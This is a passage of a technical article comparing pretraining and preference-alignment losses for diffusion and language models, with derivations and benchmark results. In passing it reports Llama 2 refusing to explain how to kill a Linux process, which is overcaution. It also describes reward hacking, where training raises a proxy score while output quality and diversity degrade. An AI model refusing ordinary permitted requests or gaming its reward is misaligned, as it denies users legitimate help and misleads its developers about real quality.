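# Mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning objectives in aligning generative models with human preferences

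## How image and language models are pretrained and then aligned

Generative models are neural networks that produce new text, images or other data. Developers usually train them in two stages. In pretraining, the first and much larger stage, the network learns to imitate a vast collection of existing examples. In preference alignment, developers fine-tune the pretrained network so that people, or a second model that approximates their judgement, rate its outputs more highly. Both stages minimise a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from what the developers want. For image models, the two stages often use quite different loss formulas, and some researchers hold that this change is itself harmful.

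### Pretraining a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, added up over the text:

L(θ) = − Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ for the probabilities it outputs. If a training text is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22 at that word, and a model that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. A language model can therefore compute the exact log-likelihood of any text in one pass through the network, which image models cannot do.

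A language model fresh from pretraining mostly just continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it starts with George W. Bush and then drifts to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling, and the calendar for 2009. Imitating the training data more closely would not fix every such problem. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of people share, but that nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

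### Pretraining an image model

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn from a forward process that adds noise to a clean image. Let x_0 be the clean image, written as a long list of numbers, ε a list of the same length filled with random draws from a bell curve, and t a noise level between 0 and 1. The noised image is

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε

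At t = 0 the image is clean and at t = 1 only noise remains. As t grows, x_t travels in a straight line from the image to the noise, with the constant velocity ε − x_0. The network, written v_θ, receives the noised image, the noise level and the text prompt, and training pushes its output towards that velocity:

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (ε − x_0)‖²

In this flow-matching loss, E denotes an average over training images, noise draws and noise levels. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.6, the noise draw is −1.0 and t = 0.25, then the noised pixel is 0.20 and the correct velocity is −1.6. A network that outputs −1.6 has in effect recovered the original pixel, because 0.20 − 0.25 × (−1.6) = 0.6.

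Many combinations of image and noise lead to the same x_t, so no network can predict the velocity exactly every time. The squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average velocity over all those combinations, and this average is what generation requires. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves against the predicted velocity in small steps until it reaches t = 0. This procedure solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and the same starting noise always gives the same image. A random variant solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE) instead. It adds a little fresh noise at each step and adjusts its direction to compensate, so that in theory the distribution of images at every noise level is the same as with the ODE.

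Older diffusion models predict the noise ε, or the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noised images. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) treats the score s and the velocity v as interchangeable, because each can be computed from the other: s = −((1 − t)·v + x_t)/t. Losses for the two differ only in how heavily they weight each noise level, and researchers use "score matching" and "flow matching" almost as synonyms.

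Papers often add classifier-free guidance at sampling time. This method runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, note that it improves quality substantially but doubles the computation needed for sampling.

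### The likelihood of an image

Many alignment methods come from work on language models and need the log-likelihood of an output. A language model's output layer gives the token probabilities needed to compute it. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) explains that running a diffusion model's reverse process draws samples from the distribution but does not give the probability density of a particular image.

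An image does have an exact likelihood under the model. For the deterministic sampler, calculating it requires following the image along its whole path to noise and adding up how much the velocity field stretches or squeezes the space around it at each point. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this calculation as computationally intensive, and training would have to repeat it for every image at every update. For a sampler that takes random steps, the exact likelihood is an integral over every chain of intermediate noisy images that could have ended in the given picture, which is no easier to compute.

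The evidence lower bound, or ELBO, avoids the path altogether. One takes the finished image, adds noise at a randomly chosen level, and measures how far the predicted velocity is from the true one:

log p_θ(x_0) ≥ − E [ ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (ε − x_0)‖² ] + constant

The constant does not depend on the network's weights, so training can ignore it. Apart from the weight (1 − t)/t, the expression in brackets is the flow-matching loss for a single image, and a few random draws of t and ε are enough for an estimate. Xue and colleagues reverse the sign and write the bound as an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. They say the gap between the bound and the exact value is relatively small.

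Pretraining an image model thus maximises likelihood only approximately, and this is deliberate. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) observe that changing the weights to follow the likelihood more strictly often makes the pictures worse, because likelihood is a poor guide to how good an image looks.

### From preference pairs to an alignment goal

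People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal answer themselves. Alignment data therefore often consist of preference pairs: a prompt x, an output y_w that a rater preferred (the winner) and an output y_l that the rater rejected (the loser). To turn such choices into a score, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward r and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference:

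P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-reward output to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances.

A reward model is a network that learns r from the pairs. Its training loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's. For language, developers often build the reward model from the language model by adding one layer that outputs a single number.

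With a reward model in hand, most alignment methods pursue one goal:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's outputs, and the second is the KL penalty. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before alignment. The KL divergence averages log(π_θ/π_ref) over the aligned model's outputs to measure how far the aligned model has moved from the reference model, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the aligned model can collapse to a few high-reward answers. Both failures are forms of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without a matching gain in what it was meant to measure.

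Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, state the same goal for image models, and in both fields it has an exact solution on paper:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward outputs. With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by about 2.7; with β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Alignment therefore aims at a different distribution from the one pretraining imitated, and this would be true even if developers kept using the pretraining loss to reach it. Nobody can sample from the solution directly, because computing Z(x) requires a sum over every possible output, so existing methods approximate it in different ways.

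### Aligning a language model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. Developers collect examples of good answers and continue training the model on them with the same next-token loss used in pretraining. The classic sequence, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with SFT, then trains a reward model, then applies reinforcement learning. Lambert describes the current practice as SFT, then preference fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

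The reinforcement learning step generally uses a policy gradient. The model generates several answers, and the reward model scores them. Each update then raises the log-likelihood of answers that scored higher than expected and lowers that of the rest. The update weights each answer by its advantage A, which is the reward minus a baseline, and follows the average of A · ∇log π_θ(y | x).

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes several updates from one batch of answers. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model generated the batch, and it clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1 to limit how far one batch can move the model. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, another network that predicts the remaining reward. The value model is typically about as large as the language model, so PPO needs a lot of memory. PPO usually subtracts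 the KL penalty from the reward at each token.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops PPO's value model. For each question, the model generates a group of answers, 64 in the paper's experiments. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 receive advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss.

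Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above and solved it for the reward: r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z(x). In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards counts, so the intractable Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the pairs and two sets of log-likelihoods:

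L_DPO = − log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The gradient of the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss raises the likelihood of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. This weighting seems essential, since the language model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues removed it.

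*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO in the same form, as the gradient of the next-token log-probability multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 for SFT, but for the other methods it depends on rewards or preferences and can be negative.

### Aligning an image model

SFT works the same way for image models, which train further on chosen pictures with the denoising loss. In a refinement called reward-weighted regression, the model generates its own pictures and trains on them with the same loss, giving more weight to those with high reward. Black and colleagues objected that the theory behind this weighting assumes an exact log-likelihood, whereas the denoising loss comes from a bound on it. They argued that the method therefore optimises the reward only very approximately.

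Their alternative, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), gives up on the likelihood of the finished image and uses the likelihood of each denoising step. It treats generation as a sequence of decisions. The situation at each step consists of the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image; the action is the next, slightly cleaner image; and the reward arrives only at the end, when the picture is complete. A random sampler draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) whose mean m_θ comes from the network and whose variance s² is fixed. The log-likelihood of one step is then easy to write down:

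log p_θ(x_{t−Δt} | x_t) = − ‖x_{t−Δt} − m_θ(x_t, t)‖² / (2s²) + constant

DDPO multiplies the gradient of each denoising step's log-likelihood by the reward of the final image and sums over all steps. A second variant, like PPO, uses each batch for several updates and clips the likelihood ratio between the updated model and the one that generated the batch. Black and colleagues' method computes the likelihood of each step exactly, but Xue and colleagues argue that these likelihoods give a noisier training signal than the pretraining loss.

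*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended policy-gradient fine-tuning to flow-matching models. The usual sampler for these models is deterministic, so it doesn't provide the randomness a policy gradient needs for exploration, and the step likelihoods are slow to compute. During training, Flow-GRPO replaced the sampler's ODE with an SDE that has the same marginal distributions, which made each step random with a Gaussian likelihood. It generated 24 images per prompt and computed GRPO's group advantage from their rewards. Training images used only 10 denoising steps, compared with 40 at test time. This lowered their quality, but the method needs only their relative ranking, and training ran more than four times as fast with no loss of final reward.

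The KL penalty also needs a substitute, since the divergence between two image distributions is as hard to evaluate as the likelihood. Cheng and colleagues describe the common remedy of penalising the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. This sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of finished images. In Flow-GRPO, the divergence at each step reduces to a weighted squared difference between the velocities predicted by the aligned and reference models.

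Diffusion-DPO, the work of Wallace and colleagues, adapts DPO to the same obstacle. Lai and colleagues derive it in stages. First they assign the reward to the whole denoising path, and the DPO loss then compares the probability of the winner's path with that of the loser's. Those paths are unobserved and can run to hundreds of steps. A standard inequality for convex functions (Jensen's) replaces the loss with an upper bound that involves only one randomly chosen step. Because each step is Gaussian, its log-likelihood ratio turns into a difference of squared errors. In the form that *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses, the loss for one pair is

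L = − log σ( −β · T · w(t) · [ (e_θ(x_w) − e_ref(x_w)) − (e_θ(x_l) − e_ref(x_l)) ] )

where x_w and x_l are the winning and losing images, T is the number of steps, w(t) is a weight, and e is the squared error in predicting the noise added to an image. The ingredients are the errors that pretraining minimises, placed inside a logistic comparison. Minimising the loss makes the model denoise winners more accurately than the reference model does, and losers less accurately. Pretraining never rewards the second.

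### How researchers measure the result

Asking people to judge every image or answer is slow, so most papers report automatic scores. To show the scale of each score, the last column of the table gives the values Liu and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available flow-matching model, before any alignment.

| Yardstick | What it is meant to capture | Where the number comes from | Before alignment |
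|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Match with the prompt and visual quality | Model trained on people's choices between images for the same prompt | 21.72 |
| HPS (Human Preference Score) | Overall human preference | Model trained on people's choices among generated images | not reported |
| ImageReward | Match with the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness | Model trained on human preference judgements | 0.87 |
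| Aesthetic score | Visual appeal, whatever the prompt | Simple model trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | Correct objects, counts, colours and positions | Object detector plus fixed rules | 0.63 |
| OCR accuracy | Legible, correctly spelled text in the image | Character errors against the requested text | 0.59 |
| Win rate | Preference for one model's outputs over another's | Human raters, or a model acting as judge | not applicable |

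GenEval and OCR accuracy come closest to checking facts. GenEval prompts describe scenes such as four giraffes or a bench to the left of a bear, and a detector checks whether the image matches. OCR accuracy is one minus an error rate, which is the number of character edits needed to correct the text divided by the text's length. The minimum score is zero. If a sign should read "OPEN" but reads "OPFN", the score is 0.75. Neither metric measures how good the image looks.

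PickScore, HPS, ImageReward and the aesthetic score are learned models of human preference, so a higher PickScore does not by itself show that people like the images more. Researchers also use win rates to evaluate both language and image models, with 50% meaning that two models are level. The reliability of a win rate depends on who or what compared the outputs. If another model compared them, the win rate is also an estimate of human preference.

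The problem is worse when the score used to evaluate a model is the same as the training reward, or closely related to it. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for GenEval with and without the KL penalty. Both versions reached 0.95 on GenEval, but without the penalty ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44, and a separate score for distortions and other low-level flaws fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, they ended at 1.03 and 4.01. The damage showed in the other scores in this case, but not when PickScore was the reward. Without the penalty, the aesthetic score rose to 6.15 and ImageReward to 1.24, even though the outputs had converged on a single style and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues suspect that the quality scores held up because they overlap with PickScore. Each of these scores also rates one image at a time, so none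 of them measures diversity.

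## The argument that changing the objective costs quality

Critics of current alignment methods for image models broadly argue that these methods replace score or flow matching with a loss that researchers designed for language models and adapted to images. They say the adapted loss suits diffusion models badly, so the aligned model ends up worse, or takes longer to train, than if developers had kept the pretraining loss. Diffusion-DPO and DDPO do both make this switch, but whether it does harm is disputed, and the critics don't all give the same reason for thinking it does.

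### Versions of the argument

In *DSPO*, Zhu, Xiao and Honavar (2025) object that methods borrowed from language models "differ from the pretraining objectives and may lead to suboptimal results", and that Diffusion-DPO minimises only a bound on the DPO loss. These objections are separate, because an exact DPO loss would remove the approximation but still differ from the pretraining objective. Approximation is also not always harmful, since pretraining relies on a bound too.

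Zhu and colleagues' remedy, direct score preference optimization (DSPO), keeps the squared error of score matching but shifts the network's prediction target towards images people prefer. DSPO beat Diffusion-DPO on most automatic scores, which they took as confirmation that matching the fine-tuning loss to the pretraining loss improves performance. The comparison does not establish this, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

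Xue and colleagues argue that a language model's pretraining and reinforcement learning both use the log-likelihood of text, and that reinforcement learning only reweights it. DDPO and its successors break this match in image models by replacing the denoising loss with the likelihood of each denoising step. Xue and colleagues prove that, apart from discretization error, this step likelihood amounts to score matching against a target that still contains noise. The noise leaves the best solution unchanged, but the training signal varies more, which slows learning. The paper's method, Advantage Weighted Matching, returns to the flow-matching loss and multiplies each image's loss by that image's advantage.

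A more recent version of the argument concerns scale. In *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026) attribute the success of large diffusion models to the simplicity of pretraining, which is regression towards a target given by a formula. They argue that existing alignment methods give up this simplicity and rely on long random sampling runs, gradients passed back through the reward model, or substitute losses. They class Advantage Weighted Matching as a substitute loss, although Xue and colleagues present it as the pretraining loss with weights. There is evidently no agreed test for whether two objectives are the same. When an image has a negative advantage, the weighted flow-matching loss pushes the network away from the correct velocity for that image, which never happens in pretraining.

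### Earlier cases

The worry about this mismatch predates work on alignment. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned by restoring words that had been replaced with a mask symbol. In *XLNet*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this symbol never occurs in the texts used for fine-tuning, and called this a "pretrain-finetune discrepancy". Their model avoided the symbol by predicting words in random order, and it outperformed BERT on 20 tasks. It also differed from BERT in other ways, including its architecture, so the result doesn't show how much the discrepancy had reduced BERT's performance.

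*ELECTRA* (2020) came closer to an answer with an experiment that kept BERT's training task but filled the gaps with plausible words from a small second network instead of the mask symbol. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 82.2 to 82.4. The full ELECTRA method, which also learns from every word in the text instead of a small fraction, reached 85.0. The discrepancy therefore hurt performance, but removing it accounted for little of the full method's gain. BERT's developers had already reduced the discrepancy by leaving some of the selected words unchanged and replacing others at random, so the 0.2 points measure only the effect of what remained.

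BERT's problem lay in the input. A closer precedent for a change of loss comes from image classification. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, worked with CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers f and each caption into a list g, and in a batch of pairs it has to find the right caption for every image. The contrastive loss for image i is

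L_i = − log [ exp(f_i · g_i) / Σ_j exp(f_i · g_j) ]

with a matching term for finding the right image for every caption. Developers who want a classifier usually drop this loss. They attach a new output layer to the image half of CLIP and train with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Goyal and colleagues instead turned each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and carried on with the contrastive loss.

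They tested the resulting classifiers on images similar to the fine-tuning data and on images that differed from it: sketches and other variants of ImageNet, and wildlife photographs from cameras not used in training.

| Method | ImageNet, accuracy (%) | ImageNet variants, accuracy (%) | Wildlife, same cameras (F1) | Wildlife, new cameras (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
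| Cross-entropy | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Cross-entropy, output layer first | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 |
| Contrastive loss, as in pretraining | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 |

Fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy lowered CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet variants by almost four points, while fine-tuning with the pretraining loss raised it. Cross-entropy also raised accuracy when developers trained the new output layer by itself before training the rest of the network, so avoiding the damage in this case did not require returning to the pretraining loss.

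Goyal and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the loss. They kept the class descriptions and kept updating both halves of CLIP, but switched to cross-entropy. On the wildlife pictures, the score fell by 2 points for the same cameras and by 0.6 for new ones, though the smaller drop is within the margin of error. Keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text half lowered the scores more, by 2.5 and 1.3 points. In a third test, they corrected a flaw in the contrastive loss, which treats two pictures of the same class in one batch as if each one's caption were wrong for the other. The correction lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a set of tumour images. They concluded that an exact match with pretraining matters, and called explaining why an open challenge. Their task had correct labels and no reward, and CLIP doesn't generate anything, so the results can suggest what to look for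 in preference alignment but can't show that the same holds there.

### Slower training, weaker alignment or lost quality

"Costs quality" covers claims of very different strength. The weakest is that changing the loss slows training, so the model needs more steps to reach the same result. The variance argument of Xue and colleagues supports only this claim, since the noisy and clean targets have the same best solution. Zhu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the finished model satisfies people less than it could have. A still more serious claim would be that the model loses abilities it had before alignment, as CLIP did on the ImageNet variants. Neither of the two main papers argues that a changed loss does this to image generators, although readers could easily take "costs quality" that way.

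The claims also need different evidence. For speed, one can measure how much computation each method takes to reach a given score. To show that one method ends in a worse place, both have to run until neither improves, because a slow method that stops early looks just like a method with a poor end point. Lost quality requires a comparison with the model before alignment, on abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the loss as

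F = C(π_ref) − C(π_θ)

where C is a model's average score on a set of benchmarks unrelated to the alignment data. If the reference model averages 0.62 and the aligned model 0.58, F is 0.04. The paper measures the success of alignment separately, as the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. A model can improve on that measure and still have a positive F.

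### Loss, target and training data

Alignment usually changes several things at once. Diffusion-DPO replaces the denoising loss with a logistic comparison, targets a distribution tilted towards preferred images, and trains on image pairs that the model did not generate. If the results are poor, any of these changes could be the cause. Each change can also occur without the others, and the work of Xue and colleagues contains an example of each.

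One experiment isolated the effect of the loss by using ordinary pretraining, with no reward or preference, on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64. One network learned to predict the clean picture. Another learned from a target computed from a less noisy version of the same picture, to imitate DDPO. Both had the same data, architecture and best possible solution, but the network with the noisy target took considerably longer to reach a given quality.

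Changing the weights on training examples can change the target, even when the loss and the data stay the same. Suppose half of the training pictures for a prompt are sharp and half are blurred. A model trained on them with flow matching learns to produce sharp pictures half of the time. If each sharp picture counts three times as much as each blurred one, the model learns to produce sharp pictures 75% of the time. Advantage Weighted Matching relies on this effect, although its weights can also be negative.

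The training data can change while the loss and target stay the same. In one experiment, the training pictures came from a model that used a running average of recent weights, rather than from the current model. A correction factor, the estimated ratio of the two models' probabilities for each picture, corrected for the difference. The final GenEval score was slightly lower than with pictures from the current model.

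Bergmeister and colleagues show why a diffusion model's target distribution can change without a change in the loss. Optimal alignment changes how likely each clean picture is, but not the rule for adding noise to a given picture. A developer who had a large sample from the optimal distribution could therefore run plain flow matching on it and obtain the optimally aligned model. No such sample exists, but the theorem establishes that alignment can keep the form of pretraining. It does not establish whether other losses do any harm.

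### The disputed case of language models

Xue and colleagues treat language models as the example to follow because both training stages use log-likelihood. Much of the literature on language models, however, describes these stages as conflicting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, calls the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On this view, the purpose of fine-tuning is to depart from the pretraining objective. Doing so improved the outputs enough that people preferred those of an aligned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

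*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the alignment tax as a drop in performance on other language tasks that accompanies the gain in preference. If a shared loss were enough to protect a model's abilities, language models should show little or no such drop.

The two accounts are compatible if we distinguish the loss from the target distribution. Reinforcement learning on text shares the log-likelihood with pretraining but aims at a different distribution. SFT is a stricter test because it uses exactly the pretraining loss, yet quality still suffers. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that found forgetting and an alignment tax after SFT-based distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers. It also reports that reasoning models recall structured knowledge better than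 their base models, so alignment does not damage every kind of knowledge.

This counts against the idea that keeping the pretraining loss is enough to preserve a model's abilities. It does not weaken the modest claim about speed for image models.

### Other explanations for lost quality

A change of loss is only one possible reason an aligned model gets worse. The other explanations predict different results from an experiment that matches the fine-tuning loss to the pretraining loss and changes nothing else.

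| Suspected cause | Result if only the loss is matched | Other changes that should help |
|---|---|---|
| The different loss formula | Quality recovers | None needed |
| Reward hacking | Damage continues, perhaps sooner if training becomes more efficient | A better reward or a stronger KL penalty |
| Poor preference data | Damage continues, and close imitation may deepen it | Better examples |
| Noisy gradients | Training speeds up if the new loss is less noisy; the end point hardly moves | Larger batches or better estimates with the old loss |
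| Samples unlike the model's own | Damage continues | Fresh samples from the current model |

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, use "objective mismatch" for the gap between reward and human preference that reward hacking exploits, which is a different problem from a mismatch between losses. They took the term from reinforcement learning for control tasks, where a system may learn to predict its surroundings accurately without learning the parts that matter for its task. In language alignment, they see the mismatch between three components that developers build separately: the reward model, the training of the language model, and the final evaluation. Reward models typically agree with human choices in only 60 to 75% of held-out cases, but developers assume that a rising reward means a better model. One symptom was the Llama 2 chat model's refusal to explain how to "kill"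 a Linux process. Reusing the pretraining loss would not make such a reward more accurate. The experiments in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* also suggest that the reward affects quality, because removing individual components from a hand-designed reward made the alignment tax worse while the training method, PPO, stayed the same.

Zhu and colleagues' own results support the explanation that poor preference data lowers quality. Many alignment methods train on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of image pairs labelled with human choices. After SFT, Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, scored higher on PickScore than the original model for 70.2% of the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. For SDXL, a stronger model, the figure was only 20.8%. SFT uses the pretraining loss in both cases, so a mismatch of losses cannot explain the drop. Zhu and colleagues note that the Pick-a-Pic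 images are worse than those SDXL already makes. For SDXL, they therefore replaced the real data in DSPO's training target with the reference model's predictions.

Noisy gradients could also explain the drop in quality, but this explanation is harder to separate from the changed objective, because Xue and colleagues think the changed loss does its harm through noisy gradients. If they are right, the flow-matching loss helps only because it is less noisy, not because it resembles pretraining, and any other way of reducing the noise should help too. Some researchers are still improving methods that don't resemble pretraining. *Precise* (2026), for example, keeps the likelihoods of the denoising steps and works on a more accurate random sampler.

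The last possible cause is also called a mismatch. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, define "reference mismatch" as the divergence between the preference data and the reference model. The difference is in the training data, not in the loss formula. They interpret DPO as assuming that the preference pairs come from the optimal model, whereas in practice the pairs often come from elsewhere. They compared pictures generated by SDXL with the training pictures for five tasks and found the smallest mismatch in general preference alignment and the largest in personalization, where a model learns to depict one object from a few photographs.

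Hong and colleagues' method, MaPO, drops the reference model and adds the ordinary denoising loss on the winning pictures, so it is unclear from its good results which change mattered. The SFT runs they used for comparison are easier to interpret. On a task meant to make pictures safer, SFT did worse as the training set grew, even though it kept the pretraining loss. The researchers had expected this because SFT trains only on the winning picture in each pair, and the unsafe pictures were among the losers.

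## What mathematical analysis shows for diffusion models

It is hard to tell from experiments whether a loss converges to a worse model or merely trains more slowly. Mathematical analysis can instead derive the loss's population minimiser, which is the model it would produce with unlimited data, a fully flexible network and perfect optimisation. For policy-gradient methods such as DDPO, the analysis indicates fairly clearly that the problem is slower training. It is less conclusive for methods that learn from preference pairs, because the proofs assume conditions that the training runs do not meet.

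### DDPO as score matching with a noisy target

DDPO raises the likelihood of the denoising steps that led to well-rated images. Written out, the likelihood of one step is a regression much like the one in pretraining. The random sampler of a flow-matching model moves from noise level t to the slightly lower level t − Δt by drawing the next image from a bell curve with

mean m_θ = x_t − [2v_θ(x_t, t) + x_t/(1 − t)]·Δt and variance 2tΔt/(1 − t)

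Inserting this mean and variance into the log-likelihood of the step and collecting the terms that contain the network's output gives

−log p_θ(x_{t−Δt} | x_t) = Δt · ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − u‖² + constant

with u = (x_t − x_{t−Δt})/(2Δt) − x_t/(2(1 − t))

The network therefore learns to predict a velocity u, as it does in pretraining, with the same weight (1 − t)/t as in the evidence lower bound. But pretraining calculates the target velocity from the clean image, as ε − x_0, while DDPO calculates it from two neighbouring images of a denoising run, both of which usually still contain noise.

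Xue and colleagues prove the general result for the score, which one can convert into the velocity. Take any noise level s below t. Under the forward process, x_t given x_s follows a bell curve, and the score of that bell curve can serve as a training target:

∇ log p(x_t | x_s) = −(x_t − a·x_s)/(t² − a²s²), with a = (1 − t)/(1 − s)

Setting s = 0 gives the clean target of pretraining, which simplifies to −ε/t. Setting s = t − Δt gives the target that DDPO uses implicitly.

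Both targets lead to the same network. To see why, fix x_t and the clean image x_0. The intermediate image x_s is still random, but it scatters around a mean that x_t and x_0 determine. The noisy target therefore equals the clean target plus a random error that averages zero and doesn't depend on the clean image. Whatever the network predicts, this error raises its expected squared loss by the same amount, d·κ(s, t), where d is the number of values in the image and

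κ(s, t) = (1 − t)²s² / [t²(t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)²)]

Adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its minimiser, so the population minimiser is the true score in both cases. But each update uses a limited number of images and noise draws, and κ is the extra variance in every dimension of the target.

To see the size of the effect in one dimension, suppose that each "image" is a single number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that t = 0.5. Knowing x_t halves the variance of ε from 1 to 0.5, so the clean target, −ε/0.5 = −2ε, has a variance of 4 × 0.5 = 2. With ten equal sampling steps, s is 0.4, κ is 3.2 and the total variance is 5.2. With a hundred steps, s is 0.49, κ is about 48 and the total variance is about 50. Matching the clean target's variance by averaging would take 2.6 times as many independent samples with ten steps and 25 times as many with a hundred.

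For small steps, κ is close to (1 − t)/(2tΔt), so halving the step size roughly doubles κ. It also doubles the number of steps in a denoising run, and therefore the number of targets. Because the added errors at different steps are independent, a method that trains on every step keeps the total noise finite, but it needs one pass through the network per step. Xue and colleagues observed slower pretraining with noisy targets on small photographs, which is consistent with this account.

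The proof considers one step at a time and relies on two idealisations. It assumes that the images x_{t−Δt} and x_t have the same joint distribution as in the forward process, and it ignores the error from moving in finite steps. A 1986 theorem on time-reversed diffusions justifies the first assumption, but only if the network's velocity is exact and the sampler adds exactly the right amount of noise. With more or less noise, a sampler can still match the forward process's distribution at each noise level while giving neighbouring images a different joint distribution. Flow-GRPO trains on ten coarse steps, so the equality can hold only approximately in its case.

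Xue and colleagues attribute the resulting bias to DDPO, since the forward process has an exact formula and needs no small steps. The opposite view can also be defended, because DDPO uses the exact step likelihoods of the coarse sampler that makes the pictures, whereas a method based on the evidence lower bound uses a substitute for the likelihood. Which method is the approximation depends on whether "the model" means the finite-step sampler or the ideal process behind it.

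The proof so far weights every denoising step equally, but DDPO weights each step by the advantage of the finished image. Xue and colleagues extend the proof by holding the finished image fixed, which makes its advantage a constant, so the same argument applies to each image. On average, DDPO's gradient equals the gradient of the advantage-weighted clean-target loss, apart from a positive factor that depends on t. This is true for the first update on a fresh batch, when the model being trained is still the one that generated the images.

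When rewards weight the loss, the result applies to the gradient of the loss, not its minimiser. If most outcomes from a noisy image would be worse than average, the weights there add up to a negative number. The weighted squared error then falls without limit as the prediction moves away from the target, so the loss has no minimum. The final aligned model depends on the KL penalty and on when training stops, so the proof cannot establish that two methods produce the same model.

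### Advantage Weighted Matching

If DDPO's gradient is on average a clean-target gradient, developers might as well use the clean target. Advantage Weighted Matching does this. Like Flow-GRPO, it generates 24 images per prompt and computes advantages from their rewards. It then adds fresh noise to each finished image at a few noise levels. For one image with advantage A, the update on a fresh batch follows the gradient of

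L_AWM = A · E[w(t) · ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (ε − x_0)‖²] + β · E[w(t) · ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)‖²]

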